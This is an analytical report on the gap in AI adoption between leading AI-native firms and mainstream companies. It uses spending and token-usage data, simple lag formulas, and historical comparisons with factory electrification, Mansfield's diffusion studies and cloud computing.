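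The table gives monthly AI spending per employee. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reported the July figures in August.

| Period | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% | Median firm | Top 10% as a multiple of the median | Top 1% as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First figures, mid-2026 | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 | 54 | 655 |
| July 2026 | $7,400 | $650 | $11.95 | 54 | 619 |
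| October 2026 | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 | 49 | 625 |

The gap in dollars grew over these months, but leading firms' spending stayed at nearly the same multiples of the median firm's. The median firm's spending rose by about 43%, slightly faster than that of the top 10%. OpenAI's ratio rose in the first half of the year, but the spending data provide no evidence that it kept rising after June.

Figures for the top 1% need some caution because they depend on few firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* revised the July figure from about $7,400 to $7,976 after late transactions arrived, and reported a 9.7% fall in August. Kharazian suggested that engineers' summer holidays might explain part of the fall.

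Spending is also an imperfect measure of use because token prices vary. The average price of a million tokens on Ramp fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the start of September, so a firm that kept its spending constant could have bought about 70% more tokens. Growth in spending therefore understates growth in use when prices fall. The spending gap also overstates the gap in use if the leading firms buy more expensive models than the rest.

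Ramp's multiple of 49 is still far above OpenAI's 8.3, although both compare the top tenth of firms with the middle. One reason is that Ramp divides spending by all employees, so a company with 500 staff that pays for 20 ChatGPT accounts has low spending per employee even if those 20 people use AI heavily. Another is that a subscription costs the same for a light user as for a fairly heavy one, whereas the bill for agents and software that buy tokens directly grows with use.

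Ramp's figures also mix AI that employees use with AI that a firm builds into its products. A startup that sells an automated receptionist pays for tokens each time a customer's phone rings, and that bill counts towards its spending per employee. Part of this gap therefore belongs to what Kim and Koning call the product channel. The effect may be growing. Kharazian reports that customer support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms are deploying customer service chatbots. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%.

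### From heavy users to AI-native firms

Neither OpenAI's ranking nor Ramp's separates AI-native companies from others. Ramp's comes closer, because Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. By his figures, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. The labs' business sales therefore depend heavily on a small group of similar firms that have little in common with mainstream companies such as manufacturers.

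TechInformed reports that among companies paying for AI, those backed by venture capital spent a median of $76 per employee in July, while those backed by private equity spent $7. Venture capital mostly funds young companies, and private equity usually buys established ones. The elevenfold gap, though crude, is therefore probably a better guide to how an ordinary startup compares with an ordinary mainstream company than the multiples of 49 or 625, which compare extreme firms with the middle. Many venture-backed startups aren't AI-native, though, so the median for AI-native firms alone is probably higher.

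The median American business doesn't use AI at all by the Census Bureau's count, so even Ramp's median firm is ahead of it. A lead over a business with zero use can't be expressed as a multiple, so the ratios in this section only make sense for firms that have already started using AI.

ITPro reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use about $7,000 worth of tokens a day. At that rate, one researcher would use up the monthly spending per employee of a firm in Ramp's top 1% in a day and a half. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a piece for the research organisation Epoch AI, values the researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own cost may be quite different. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. It adds that they also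 had much more computing power, so the agents can't be the only reason.

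## How many months or years behind are mainstream companies?

Mainstream companies that already use AI are probably six months to a little over a year behind the heaviest users, meaning the leaders were at the same level that long ago. At their recent growth rate, mainstream companies would need two to three years to reach the leaders' June 2026 level. Published estimates range from "many months" to ten years, mainly because they measure different things.

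### Turning a ratio into time

Time behind is how long ago the leaders used AI as much as the followers do now. Catch-up time is how long the followers will need to catch up from their present level. If each group's use grows at a steady percentage rate, both can be calculated from those rates and the ratio between the two groups' use.

The length of the lag depends on whether one calculates it from the leaders' growth or the followers'. Suppose the leaders use eight times as much AI as the followers, which is three doublings. If the leaders' use doubles every three months, they were at the followers' current level nine months ago. If the followers' use doubles once a year, they need three years to reach the leaders' current level.

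Most ratios aren't a whole number of doublings, so the general formulas use natural logarithms:

time behind = ln R / g

catch-up time = ln R / f

Here R is the leaders' use divided by the followers', and g and f are the leaders' and followers' growth rates. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which use grows in a month or a year. Going back T months divides the leaders' use by e^(gT), so time behind is the T at which e^(gT) equals R. Going forward T months multiplies the followers' use by e^(fT), so the second formula gives the T at which e^(fT) equals R. The two times are equal if both groups grow equally fast, and the difference between them grows as the leaders' growth rate rises further above the followers'.

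### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI reported that its leading customers used AI 2.6 times as much as the typical customer in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. Typical firms' use grew 1.9- to 2.8-fold over the past year. The calculation below, which converts these figures into time, is not OpenAI's. It assumes that typical firms' use grew 2.4-fold in a year, near the middle of that range.

Typical firms would need 2.4 years, or about 29 months, to catch up (ln 8.3 / ln 2.4 = 2.12 / 0.875 = 2.4).

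Calculating how far mainstream companies trail the leaders in time requires the leaders' growth rate, which OpenAI doesn't publish. It can be estimated from the ratio of the leaders' use to mainstream companies' use, which rose from 2.6 to 8.3 in five months, a factor of 3.2. Mainstream growth of 2.4 times a year is a factor of 1.44 over five months, so the leaders' use must have grown by a factor of 3.2 × 1.44, or about 4.6. At that rate, the leaders' use takes about seven months to grow 8.3-fold (5 × ln 8.3 / ln 4.6), which puts mainstream companies about seven months behind.

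Seven months is probably too low. In January the leaders' use was 2.6 times the typical firm's that month and 1.8 times the typical firm's in June. They had therefore passed the typical firm's June level before January, and how long before depends on how fast they grew in 2025. The seven-month figure assumes they were already growing as fast as in early 2026, and slower growth would mean they passed that level earlier. They can't have grown at the early-2026 pace for long, because the ratio of their use to the typical firm's would then have been below 1 in the summer of 2025. That is impossible, since the leaders are the top tenth of customers and the typical firm is in the middle.

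If the leaders instead grew no faster than typical firms before January, the ratio stayed at 2.6 and the time behind is ln 2.6 / 0.875, or about 13 months. The leaders probably grew somewhat faster than that, because OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI*, published in December 2025, already described leading organisations as "pulling ahead". The time behind is therefore most likely between seven and 13 months. The table shows how much the results depend on typical firms' growth.

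| Typical firms' growth in a year | Catch-up time | Time behind, if leaders always grew as fast as in early 2026 | Time behind, if leaders grew no faster than typical firms before January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 40 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| 2.4 times | 29 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 2.8 times | 25 months | 7 months | 11 months |

The leaders' surge in early 2026 tripled OpenAI's ratio and more than doubled catch-up time. At growth of 2.4 times a year, typical firms in January were 13 months away from the level the leaders had reached by then, and in June they were 29 months away from the leaders' new level. The surge has so far had no effect on time behind, because all of it took place above the level that typical firms had reached by June.

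With a 29-month lag, typical firms would reach the leaders' June 2026 level in about November 2028. The leaders' use will have grown by then, but not at its recent pace of 4.6 times every five months, which would multiply it about 7,000-fold. These times measure the gap between two positions in a monthly ranking rather than between particular companies.

Ramp's data on AI spending per employee give a similar catch-up time. At its July-to-October pace, the median firm would need about 37 months to reach the top tenth's October level. But the formula for time behind gives an unrealistic answer here. The top tenth's spending grew only 23% over the same three months, and at that rate it would have reached the median firm's October level almost five years ago, before ChatGPT came out. The top tenth's spending must have grown much faster at some earlier point, so its actual lead is shorter than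 the formula implies.

### OpenAI's own departments

Another way to measure the lag is to find when a leader passed the level of adoption that followers have now reached. This method requires a dated record of the leader's adoption, but it doesn't assume steady growth. OpenAI has published such a record of its own staff's move from ChatGPT to its agent, Codex.

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 and reports that through August its average worker generated less than 10% of their tokens with it. The average engineer passed 50% by December and, according to Johnston and colleagues, 90% by March 2026. In the legal and recruiting departments, the share was still close to zero in January. It rose gradually to about 20% by early April and then reached about 75% within a month.

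Johnston and colleagues write that outside organisations in June 2026 looked quite similar to OpenAI in the second half of 2025. In both, engineers relied on agents far more than other staff did. That puts outside organisations five to 11 months behind OpenAI. The comparison is loose because it matches a general pattern, not a level of use. The paper's figures by occupation allow a closer match.

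| Share of the average user's tokens from Codex | Outside organisations, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | When OpenAI's staff passed the outside level | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 99% | Between April and December 2025 | 6 to 14 months |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | Over 85% | Probably January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

The range for engineers is wide because neither source gives the month in which OpenAI's engineers passed 26.8%. It can't have been before Codex existed or after they reached 50%. Autumn 2025 is most plausible because the company-wide average was still so low in August. That would put outside engineers roughly seven to nine months behind.

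Lawyers outside OpenAI are four or five months behind OpenAI's own lawyers. This is a shorter lag than for engineers, although the gap in current use is larger for lawyers. The lag is short because OpenAI's lawyers hardly used agents until early 2026, so it doesn't show that lawyers elsewhere adopted them quickly. It grows by a month every month for as long as those lawyers' use stays at its current level.

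A company can also be only months behind a leader that uses many times more AI. OpenAI's median engineer generated 27 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If engineers at an insurer had only reached OpenAI's November level by June, they would have been seven months behind. But if their use then grew 2.4 times a year, they would need almost four years to reach OpenAI's June level.

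These comparisons may overstate how far outside engineers lag, because some of them write code with other suppliers' agents, which OpenAI's own staff presumably use much less. They are also little help in estimating how far ahead the typical AI-native startup is.

### How fast followers could catch up

The 29-month catch-up time is based on typical firms continuing to grow at last year's pace. The move to agents could make them grow much faster, as it did for the leaders.

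The share of the average outside engineer's tokens that came from Codex quintupled between January and June, from about 5% to 26.8%. It can't quintuple again without passing 100%, so an S-shaped logistic curve is a better guide than exponential growth. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in early September 2026 and 90% in March 2027. OpenAI's engineers passed those marks by December 2025 and March 2026, so outside engineers would be about nine months behind at 50% and a year behind at 90%. They would reach 99%, where OpenAI's engineers were in June, in about October 2027. That catch-up time of 16 months is a little over half of the catch-up time for tokens. This is a rough projection from only two points, and outside engineers may level off well below 100%.

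OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters moved faster than its engineers, going from 20% to 75% in about a month, whereas the engineers took roughly three months to go from 50% to 90%. The lawyers and recruiters started later, with better tools and colleagues who already knew how to use them. Johnston and colleagues add that OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback as part of a company-wide push. A mainstream company that did the same might move its office staff to agents in a few months, but few have OpenAI's advantages.

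Other companies show some signs of a similar movement. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and fivefold in engineering, though legal work started from almost nothing. Lawyers at these companies could be where OpenAI's lawyers were in January, just before their use rose steeply, or they could be trying the tool and going no further.

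The gap was still widening in the spring among the heaviest users. Johnston and colleagues found that between early April and June, the total time agents ran each day for users at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% at OpenAI but only about 25% at outside organisations.

The only more recent figures, from Newsroom America, cover the average business user's requests from April to November. If tokens grew only as fast as all requests (1.4-fold), a group 8.3 times behind would need about 45 months to catch up. If they grew as fast as requests to the strongest models (3.5-fold), it would need about 12 months. The actual time is probably in between, because requests to the strongest models tend to produce more tokens. The average also includes the leaders, so usage at typical firms may have grown more slowly.

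### What executives and analysts estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that keen individual developers and young startups adopt any given product "many months faster" than a large enterprise that sells food, which has to get legal, security and budget approval first (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He added that big companies were nevertheless adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

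In the same interview, Amodei gave a longer estimate for how long AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center" would take, once invented, to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He thought it might take one or two years. He could stretch this to five but was sceptical that it would take so long. This estimate covers the delay before sales spread across the whole economy, not the gap between two groups of companies.

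Anthropic earns more if companies adopt AI quickly, which is a reason to discount an optimistic forecast from Amodei, its chief executive. But he also has a strong incentive not to be too optimistic, because Anthropic must commit to data centres a year or two in advance. He told Patel that misjudging the timing of revenue by a couple of years could be "ruinous".

Aaron Levie, who runs Box, expects the lag to be much longer. Box stores and manages documents for companies, including 68% of the Fortune 500. In CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering*, he says that bringing agents to office work outside software engineering will take "years and years", mainly because agents have far better access to data in software engineering and their work there is easier to check.

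The only specific number for Levie's view comes from *The real economy hasn't felt AI yet*, a Browserbase company blog post about a podcast he appeared on. It reports that he thinks closing the gap is a "five to ten year project". The phrase is the blog's paraphrase of Levie, so it deserves less weight than his direct statements. Levie's company, Box, sells software for managing companies' data, and Browserbase sells browsers that let agents reach older systems, so both benefit from the idea that the hard part is connecting agents to companies' data.

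In April 2026 Levie discussed the same subject with Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the conversation in *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn’t* and concludes, in his words rather than theirs, that the difference "could take years to close". Sinofsky said that any company with a thousand employees or more than ten years of history has many systems that still need to be connected, and that AI doesn't help with this.

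Creative Reason's *The Diffusion Gap* (2026), a blog summary of a conversation among the three, is more specific. It predicts a difficult two-year transition in which startups pull further ahead of large companies, and a good outcome after ten years. In it, Sinofsky describes a cousin who joined a bank just before spreadsheets arrived. At first she supervised interns who could use them, and two years later she was using them herself. The story reasonably illustrates how quickly one person can adapt, but it's much weaker evidence about a bank with 200,000 employees, which has to change its systems as well as its staff.

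In Horses for Sources' *How wide is your firm's AI Velocity Gap?*, the analyst firm HFS expects individual office workers to see massive productivity gains within 12 to 18 months, while enterprises spend three to five years on governance, new workflows and managing change. That would put enterprises one and a half to four years behind individuals. Although this compares enterprises with individuals rather than with AI-native companies, it is relevant because a small startup can change its habits almost as easily as one person can.

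The longer lags reported in the press often refer to how long a technology takes to affect productivity. For example, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that computers took 15 years to show up properly in economic data. Such a delay could occur even if every company adopted a technology on the same day.

All of these estimates are judgements from experience. None of the people who made them showed a calculation or defined what would count as catching up.

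### Why the answers run from months to years

Most of the disagreement disappears once it's clear which two events each estimate separates.

| Estimate | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers, time behind | Leading customers reach a given level of use | Typical customers reach the same level | About 7 to 13 months |
| Johnston and colleagues | OpenAI's staff show a given pattern of agent use | Outside organisations show a similar one | 5 to 11 months |
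| Amodei | Startups adopt a product | Large enterprises adopt it | "Many months" |
| OpenAI's customers, catch-up time | Leading customers reach their June 2026 level | Typical customers reach that level | About 25 to 40 months |
| Horses for Sources | Individuals become much more productive | Enterprises have rebuilt their workflows | 1.5 to 4 years |
| Levie, as Browserbase reports him | Now | Agents work well throughout large companies | 5 to 10 years |

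The shorter estimates are of how long mainstream companies take to start using a product, or to reach a level of use that the leaders passed some time ago. The longer ones are of how long they take to reach the leaders' present level or to reorganise their work. A food distributor might buy a coding agent nine months after a startup does, then need another six years before agents can handle most of its orders, because its order system is old and only a few employees understand it. In that case, Amodei's estimate would be right about the purchase and Levie's about the orders.

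The size of the gap also depends on which followers are measured. OpenAI's typical customers already pay for AI and use it regularly, but most American employers still use no generative AI, by the Census Bureau's count. These businesses are where the earliest users were before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they are at least four years behind those users. They would not necessarily need four years to catch up with ordinary users, though, because they can buy the same subscription and start with the current models.

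People also disagree about whether better models speed up adoption. Browserbase quotes Levie saying that the rate of diffusion "doesn't really change with model capability progress", because it depends on people, processes and bureaucracy. If he's right, followers will keep growing at roughly their present rate, and the longer catch-up times are more realistic.

Some of Levie's own advice suggests otherwise. He told CXOTalk that a company whose ambitious AI project fails should almost always try again six months later, and gave the example of a task that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 couldn't do but its newer Fable model could. Browserbase also reports his view that models will keep improving greatly during the years companies need to adopt them, so late starters will have much better tools than the leaders had. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have benefited in this way when they surpassed the engineers'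 earlier pace.

OpenAI's December report, as described by Newsroom America, compared 19 types of department using GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks. Departments tended to shift more of their requests to the strongest models when GPT-5.6 had improved more at their kind of work, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 19 types of department, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The finding also concerns which model people choose, and a company can switch to a better model without giving AI any more of its work.

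## How long did companies take to adopt earlier technologies?

In the mid-twentieth century, it typically took five to ten years for half the major firms in an industry to adopt an important new technique. Most railroads took more than eight years to switch completely from steam to diesel. American factories took about four decades to get from their first electric motors to large productivity gains from electricity. AI has spread faster than these technologies did, by most counts of who uses it at all, but it's much less clear that companies are reorganising their work around it any faster.

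### Electric motors in old factories

The economist Paul David compared the computer with the electric dynamo to explain why a powerful technology can take decades to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) develops his account, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what changed on the factory floor.

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

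Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and factory layout. In textile mills, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The change was easy, but steam was usually cheaper for a plant that already had a large steam engine.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady ran 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Workers could switch off any group they weren't using, and factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

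The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, which was called unit drive. Factories could then place machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Without shafts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and those with good results may have been more likely to report them. Unit drive became the most common method only around the 1920s.

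The table combines Devine's figures for electric motors with David and Wright's for productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery | Annual productivity growth in US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 0.7% (1889–1909) |
| 1909 | 25% | 0.2% (1909–19) |
| 1919 | 53% | 5.3% (1919–29) |
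| 1929 | 78% | Just under 2% (1929–37) |

Electric motors' share rose 28 points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s, yet productivity barely grew in the first decade and surged in the second. Counting motors would not have been enough to predict when productivity would rise. Counts of firms that use AI have the same weakness, especially as two-thirds of those firms told the Census Bureau that AI only supported tasks people were already doing.

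The surge had causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. They also suggest that the First World War may have delayed unit drive. So the four decades partly reflect events unrelated to how quickly factories could learn to use motors.

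### Why electrification took so long, and who caught up

According to David and Wright, the delay was mainly because the old factories still worked. Replacing them didn't pay, so many owners added motors to what they had. Devine reports that power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were building new premises, which could design the whole plant around electric power. At least one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

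A new factory in 1915 had much the same advantage as an AI-native startup has today, because neither had to fit the technology into an older way of working. Electrification was also delayed because cheap power from central stations became widely available only after about 1914, and because toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. The comparison with AI is weaker here, since an established company can buy the same models as a startup on the same day, though it may still have old software that an agent can't easily use.

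Countries that electrified later did so faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's factories, using borrowed technology, had moved further from steam than America's by 1930. David and Wright argue that this was because followers could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. In Japan, small motors also let small weaving firms mechanise for the first time, and electrification was about as profitable for them as for large ones.

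Britain's experience also shows that a country can catch up in using a technology without matching the leader's productivity growth. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright think one reason may be that American firms had a better supply of workers with a secondary education and long experience of adapting to high wages.

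### How fast firms followed their rivals

Electrification is a single case, and writers on AI may choose it because it was slow. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a more systematic study of how 12 innovations spread among major firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that it took five to ten years on average, and often longer, for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, adds that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to do so.

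Mansfield assumed that a firm still holding out is more likely to adopt when more of its rivals have done so, when the innovation is more profitable, and when it costs less to install. In its simplest form, his model is

new adopters in a year = b × A × (N − A) / N,

where N is the number of firms, A is the number that have already adopted, and b is a speed that depends on profit and cost. If N is 100 and b is 0.5, an industry with ten adopters gains 4.5 more in a year, one with 50 gains 12.5, and one with 90 gains 4.5 again. Adoption therefore follows the S-shaped logistic curve from the start of this report.

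Profitability and the size of the investment explained about nine-tenths of the differences in speed, though a sample of only 12 innovations calls for some caution. Metcalfe's main objection is that b needn't stay constant, because an innovation usually improves and changes in price as it spreads. This matters a great deal for AI, where a firm that starts a year late buys a much better product than the first adopters did.

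Firms usually started using an innovation sooner if they were large or if their managers were younger and better educated. Innovations spread more slowly when they required new knowledge, new behaviour or coordination between several organisations. Large American firms have also been quicker than small ones to start using AI, but the heaviest users include many young startups. The innovations Mansfield studied were mostly expensive equipment, which favoured firms with capital. An AI subscription costs little, so lack of money is less of an obstacle for small firms.

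The Census Bureau found that 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, up about ten points since February. At that pace, the share will reach 50% in the first half of 2027, between four and five years after ChatGPT came out. That is slightly faster than the average in Mansfield's study. But the bureau counts even very light use, whereas coal companies in Mansfield's study had to buy equipment such as a continuous mining machine to count as adopters. Some firms also used other kinds of AI long before ChatGPT, so counting from an earlier date would make AI adoption look slower.

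Starting to use a technology is only part of adopting it. Mansfield also studied 30 railroads that replaced steam locomotives with diesel ones. More than 70% took over eight years to finish, and 10% took over 14. A diesel locomotive does the same job as a steam one, so the railroads had less to rethink than a company that reorganises its office work around agents. But they had to buy every new locomotive, and many of the old ones presumably still ran.

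Firms that started late tended to replace their old methods faster once they began. Mansfield found the same pattern among countries, and OpenAI's lawyers similarly moved to agents faster than its engineers had. This pattern gives some reason to think mainstream companies could speed up, so a catch-up time based on their recent growth may be too long.

Mansfield and his colleagues also measured the cost and time needed to copy a rival's new product, using 48 products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. But for about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that outsiders couldn't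 get. A company trying to copy the way an AI-native rival works may face a similar problem, even though both can buy the same model.

### Shorter delays but lasting gaps in use

Economists have also compared how technologies spread across countries, using records that go back two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner.

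This figure measures the time from a technology's invention to its adoption by a country, and some of the countries were very poor. It isn't comparable with the seven to 13 months between adoption by OpenAI's leading customers and adoption by its typical ones.

More relevant to AI is the distinction between arriving late and using a technology less. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simple version of the curve behind the method. With some of the notation changed, it is

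ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − s − D),

where t is the year, s is the year of invention, and D is the delay before the technology reaches the country. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down.

Unlike a lower value of a, a delay in adoption matters less as time passes. Suppose c is 1, so that use grows in proportion to the years since adoption, and two otherwise identical countries adopt a technology ten years apart, the first as soon as it is invented. Twenty years after the invention, the first country uses it twice as much as the second (20 against 10). After 100 years, it uses it only 11% more (100 against 90). If the second country instead adopts at once but has a lower a that halves its use, it still uses the technology half as much after 100 years.

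Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries' delays in adopting technologies moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology grew. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. In their model, these patterns account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820. Delays mattered most in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity mattered most in the twentieth.

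Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, a rate that closes half of a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This result and the previous one can both be true, because countries may draw closer together as any one technology spreads but still end up further apart on newer technologies than on older ones.

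Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average delay fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of this fall is probably an artifact of the data, because nobody can yet have observed a 30-year delay for a technology invented in 2005. They also found early signs that poorer countries are catching up in how intensively they use the newest technologies. If that continues, digital technologies may be an exception to the earlier pattern.

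OpenAI's typical customers are also only a short time behind its leading customers, but they use AI much less intensively. This difference in intensity won't necessarily last. If the ratio between the two groups' usage mostly reflects the leaders' recent surge, it should shrink once their growth slows. It will stay high if typical firms have less use for AI or never reorganise enough to use it heavily. Ramp's spending data cover too few months to show which explanation is right.

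Some evidence suggests lasting gaps between firms as well as between countries. In a study for the OECD, the economists Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that from the early 2000s the most productive firms in each industry pulled away from the rest. They saw this partly as a sign that new technology and methods were spreading more slowly from the leaders to other firms. But a firm can be more productive for reasons other than technology, such as market power or a valuable brand. The firms in the study's leading group can also change from year to year, as those in OpenAI's do from month to month.

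### Cloud computing

Cloud computing is a closer comparison to AI than electric motors are, because companies rent it over the internet and need no new buildings. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. Eurostat found that just under a fifth of EU enterprises with at least ten employees bought cloud services in 2014, and about 45% did in 2023. Cloud computing therefore took about 17 years to approach half of these businesses, even though a firm could start using it within a day.

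A fifth of the same group of enterprises used AI in 2025. If adoption then grew at the pace of cloud computing, it would reach 45% in 2034. AI is currently spreading faster than that. Its adoption rose by 6.5 percentage points in 2025, while cloud adoption rose by an average of about three points a year between 2014 and 2023. Neither figure measures how extensively companies use the technology.

### Will AI be different?

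The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They distinguish between improving AI models, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which takes its own time. In their view, a sudden advance in the models would not bring an equally sudden change in how companies work. Factory electrification is one of their main examples.

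Appel and colleagues at Anthropic emphasise how quickly people have adopted AI. The share of US employees who said they used it at work doubled from 20% to 40% in the two years to 2025. They say the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two, and the personal computer took 20 years to reach most American homes after it reached the mass market in 1981. They attribute AI's speed of adoption to its usefulness, its ability to run on existing digital infrastructure, and the ease of using it by typing or speaking.

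These comparisons cover people and households, and they mostly measure whether someone uses a technology at all. A family in 1985 had to spend a large sum on a computer, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. AI has spread fast in large part because people had already bought computers and internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that the comparison with the personal computer leaves out the PC's cost and how many hours people use each technology. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI is spreading at record speed, though the adoption figures come from outside researchers.

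The four decades that electrification took are likely to be far too long as a forecast for AI. Factories had to replace motors, machines and sometimes whole buildings, and a company that adopts AI can skip most of that. The order of events is a better guide. Manufacturers bought motors well before they redesigned their factories to make the most of them.

Johnston and colleagues offer more direct evidence that organisations matter. They found large differences in the use of agents between OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and individuals. They reason that if use depended only on what the models can do, it would look similar wherever the same model is available. They suggest that it also depends on access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. The comparison can't separate the effects of these factors from those of the other advantages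 OpenAI's staff have.

Unlike nearly every earlier technology, AI may also help companies adopt it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could do some of the work that skilled workers used to do in figuring out how to use a new technology. An electric motor couldn't draw up a new floor plan, but an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records. The agent can't decide which department gives up control of those records, though, and such decisions could still take a large company years.

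## How do AI-native firms organise their work?

AI-native startups have smaller teams than other startups of the same age and industry, with a larger share of engineers and fewer managers and junior staff. In the best-documented cases, agents do much of the routine work from written instructions, while people choose the tasks and check results where a mistake would be serious. The evidence on team size comes from a large academic study, but nearly all the evidence on daily work comes from the companies themselves or from firms that want to sell to them.

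### Smaller teams and fewer managers

Kim and Koning compared AI-native startups with other startups. Their main sample was 2,891 companies that went through Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young firms, between early 2020 and late 2024. According to *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of the paper, 990 of them (34%) counted as AI-native because they had publicly tagged themselves as AI startups.

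The second sample came from PitchBook, a database of private companies, and covered tens of thousands of US startups that closed their first round of venture funding between 2020 and 2024. For this sample, the researchers trained software to estimate how likely a company was to be an AI firm, based on its description. Given an AI startup and a non-AI startup, the software would score the AI startup higher about 81% of the time.

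The researchers then looked up the companies' staff in January 2025 records from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The records cover 77% of the Y Combinator startups and show how many people each firm employs, what they do, and how senior they are on a seven-level scale. The researchers compared each firm with others in its industry and cohort, for example a health startup from 2023 with other health startups from 2023.

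HCAMag reports that the average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 workers, 69% fewer than the 42 at the average non-AI startup. Within the same industry and cohort, the gap shrinks to 25%, probably because more of the AI startups are recent. In the PitchBook sample, AI startups are 12% smaller. Misclassified companies may explain part of the difference between the samples, since they make the AI and non-AI groups look more alike.

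In the Y Combinator sample, engineers' share of staff is 13% (five percentage points) higher at AI startups than at other startups, and senior workers' share is about 20% higher. The shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15% lower, and the hierarchy is half a level shallower. The gap in size lasts at least three years after a startup leaves the programme.

Engineers make up a larger share of AI-native startups, but because the teams are smaller, these startups seem to employ slightly fewer engineers than their peers, and considerably fewer junior staff. For a conventional startup with 20 employees, these averages imply about eight engineers and five entry-level workers. Its AI-native counterpart would have 15 employees, including six or seven engineers and three or four entry-level workers. HCAMag contrasts this with research in which AI tools help inexperienced workers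 most. Both findings could be right, because a firm may hire fewer junior staff if AI lets each of them do more work.

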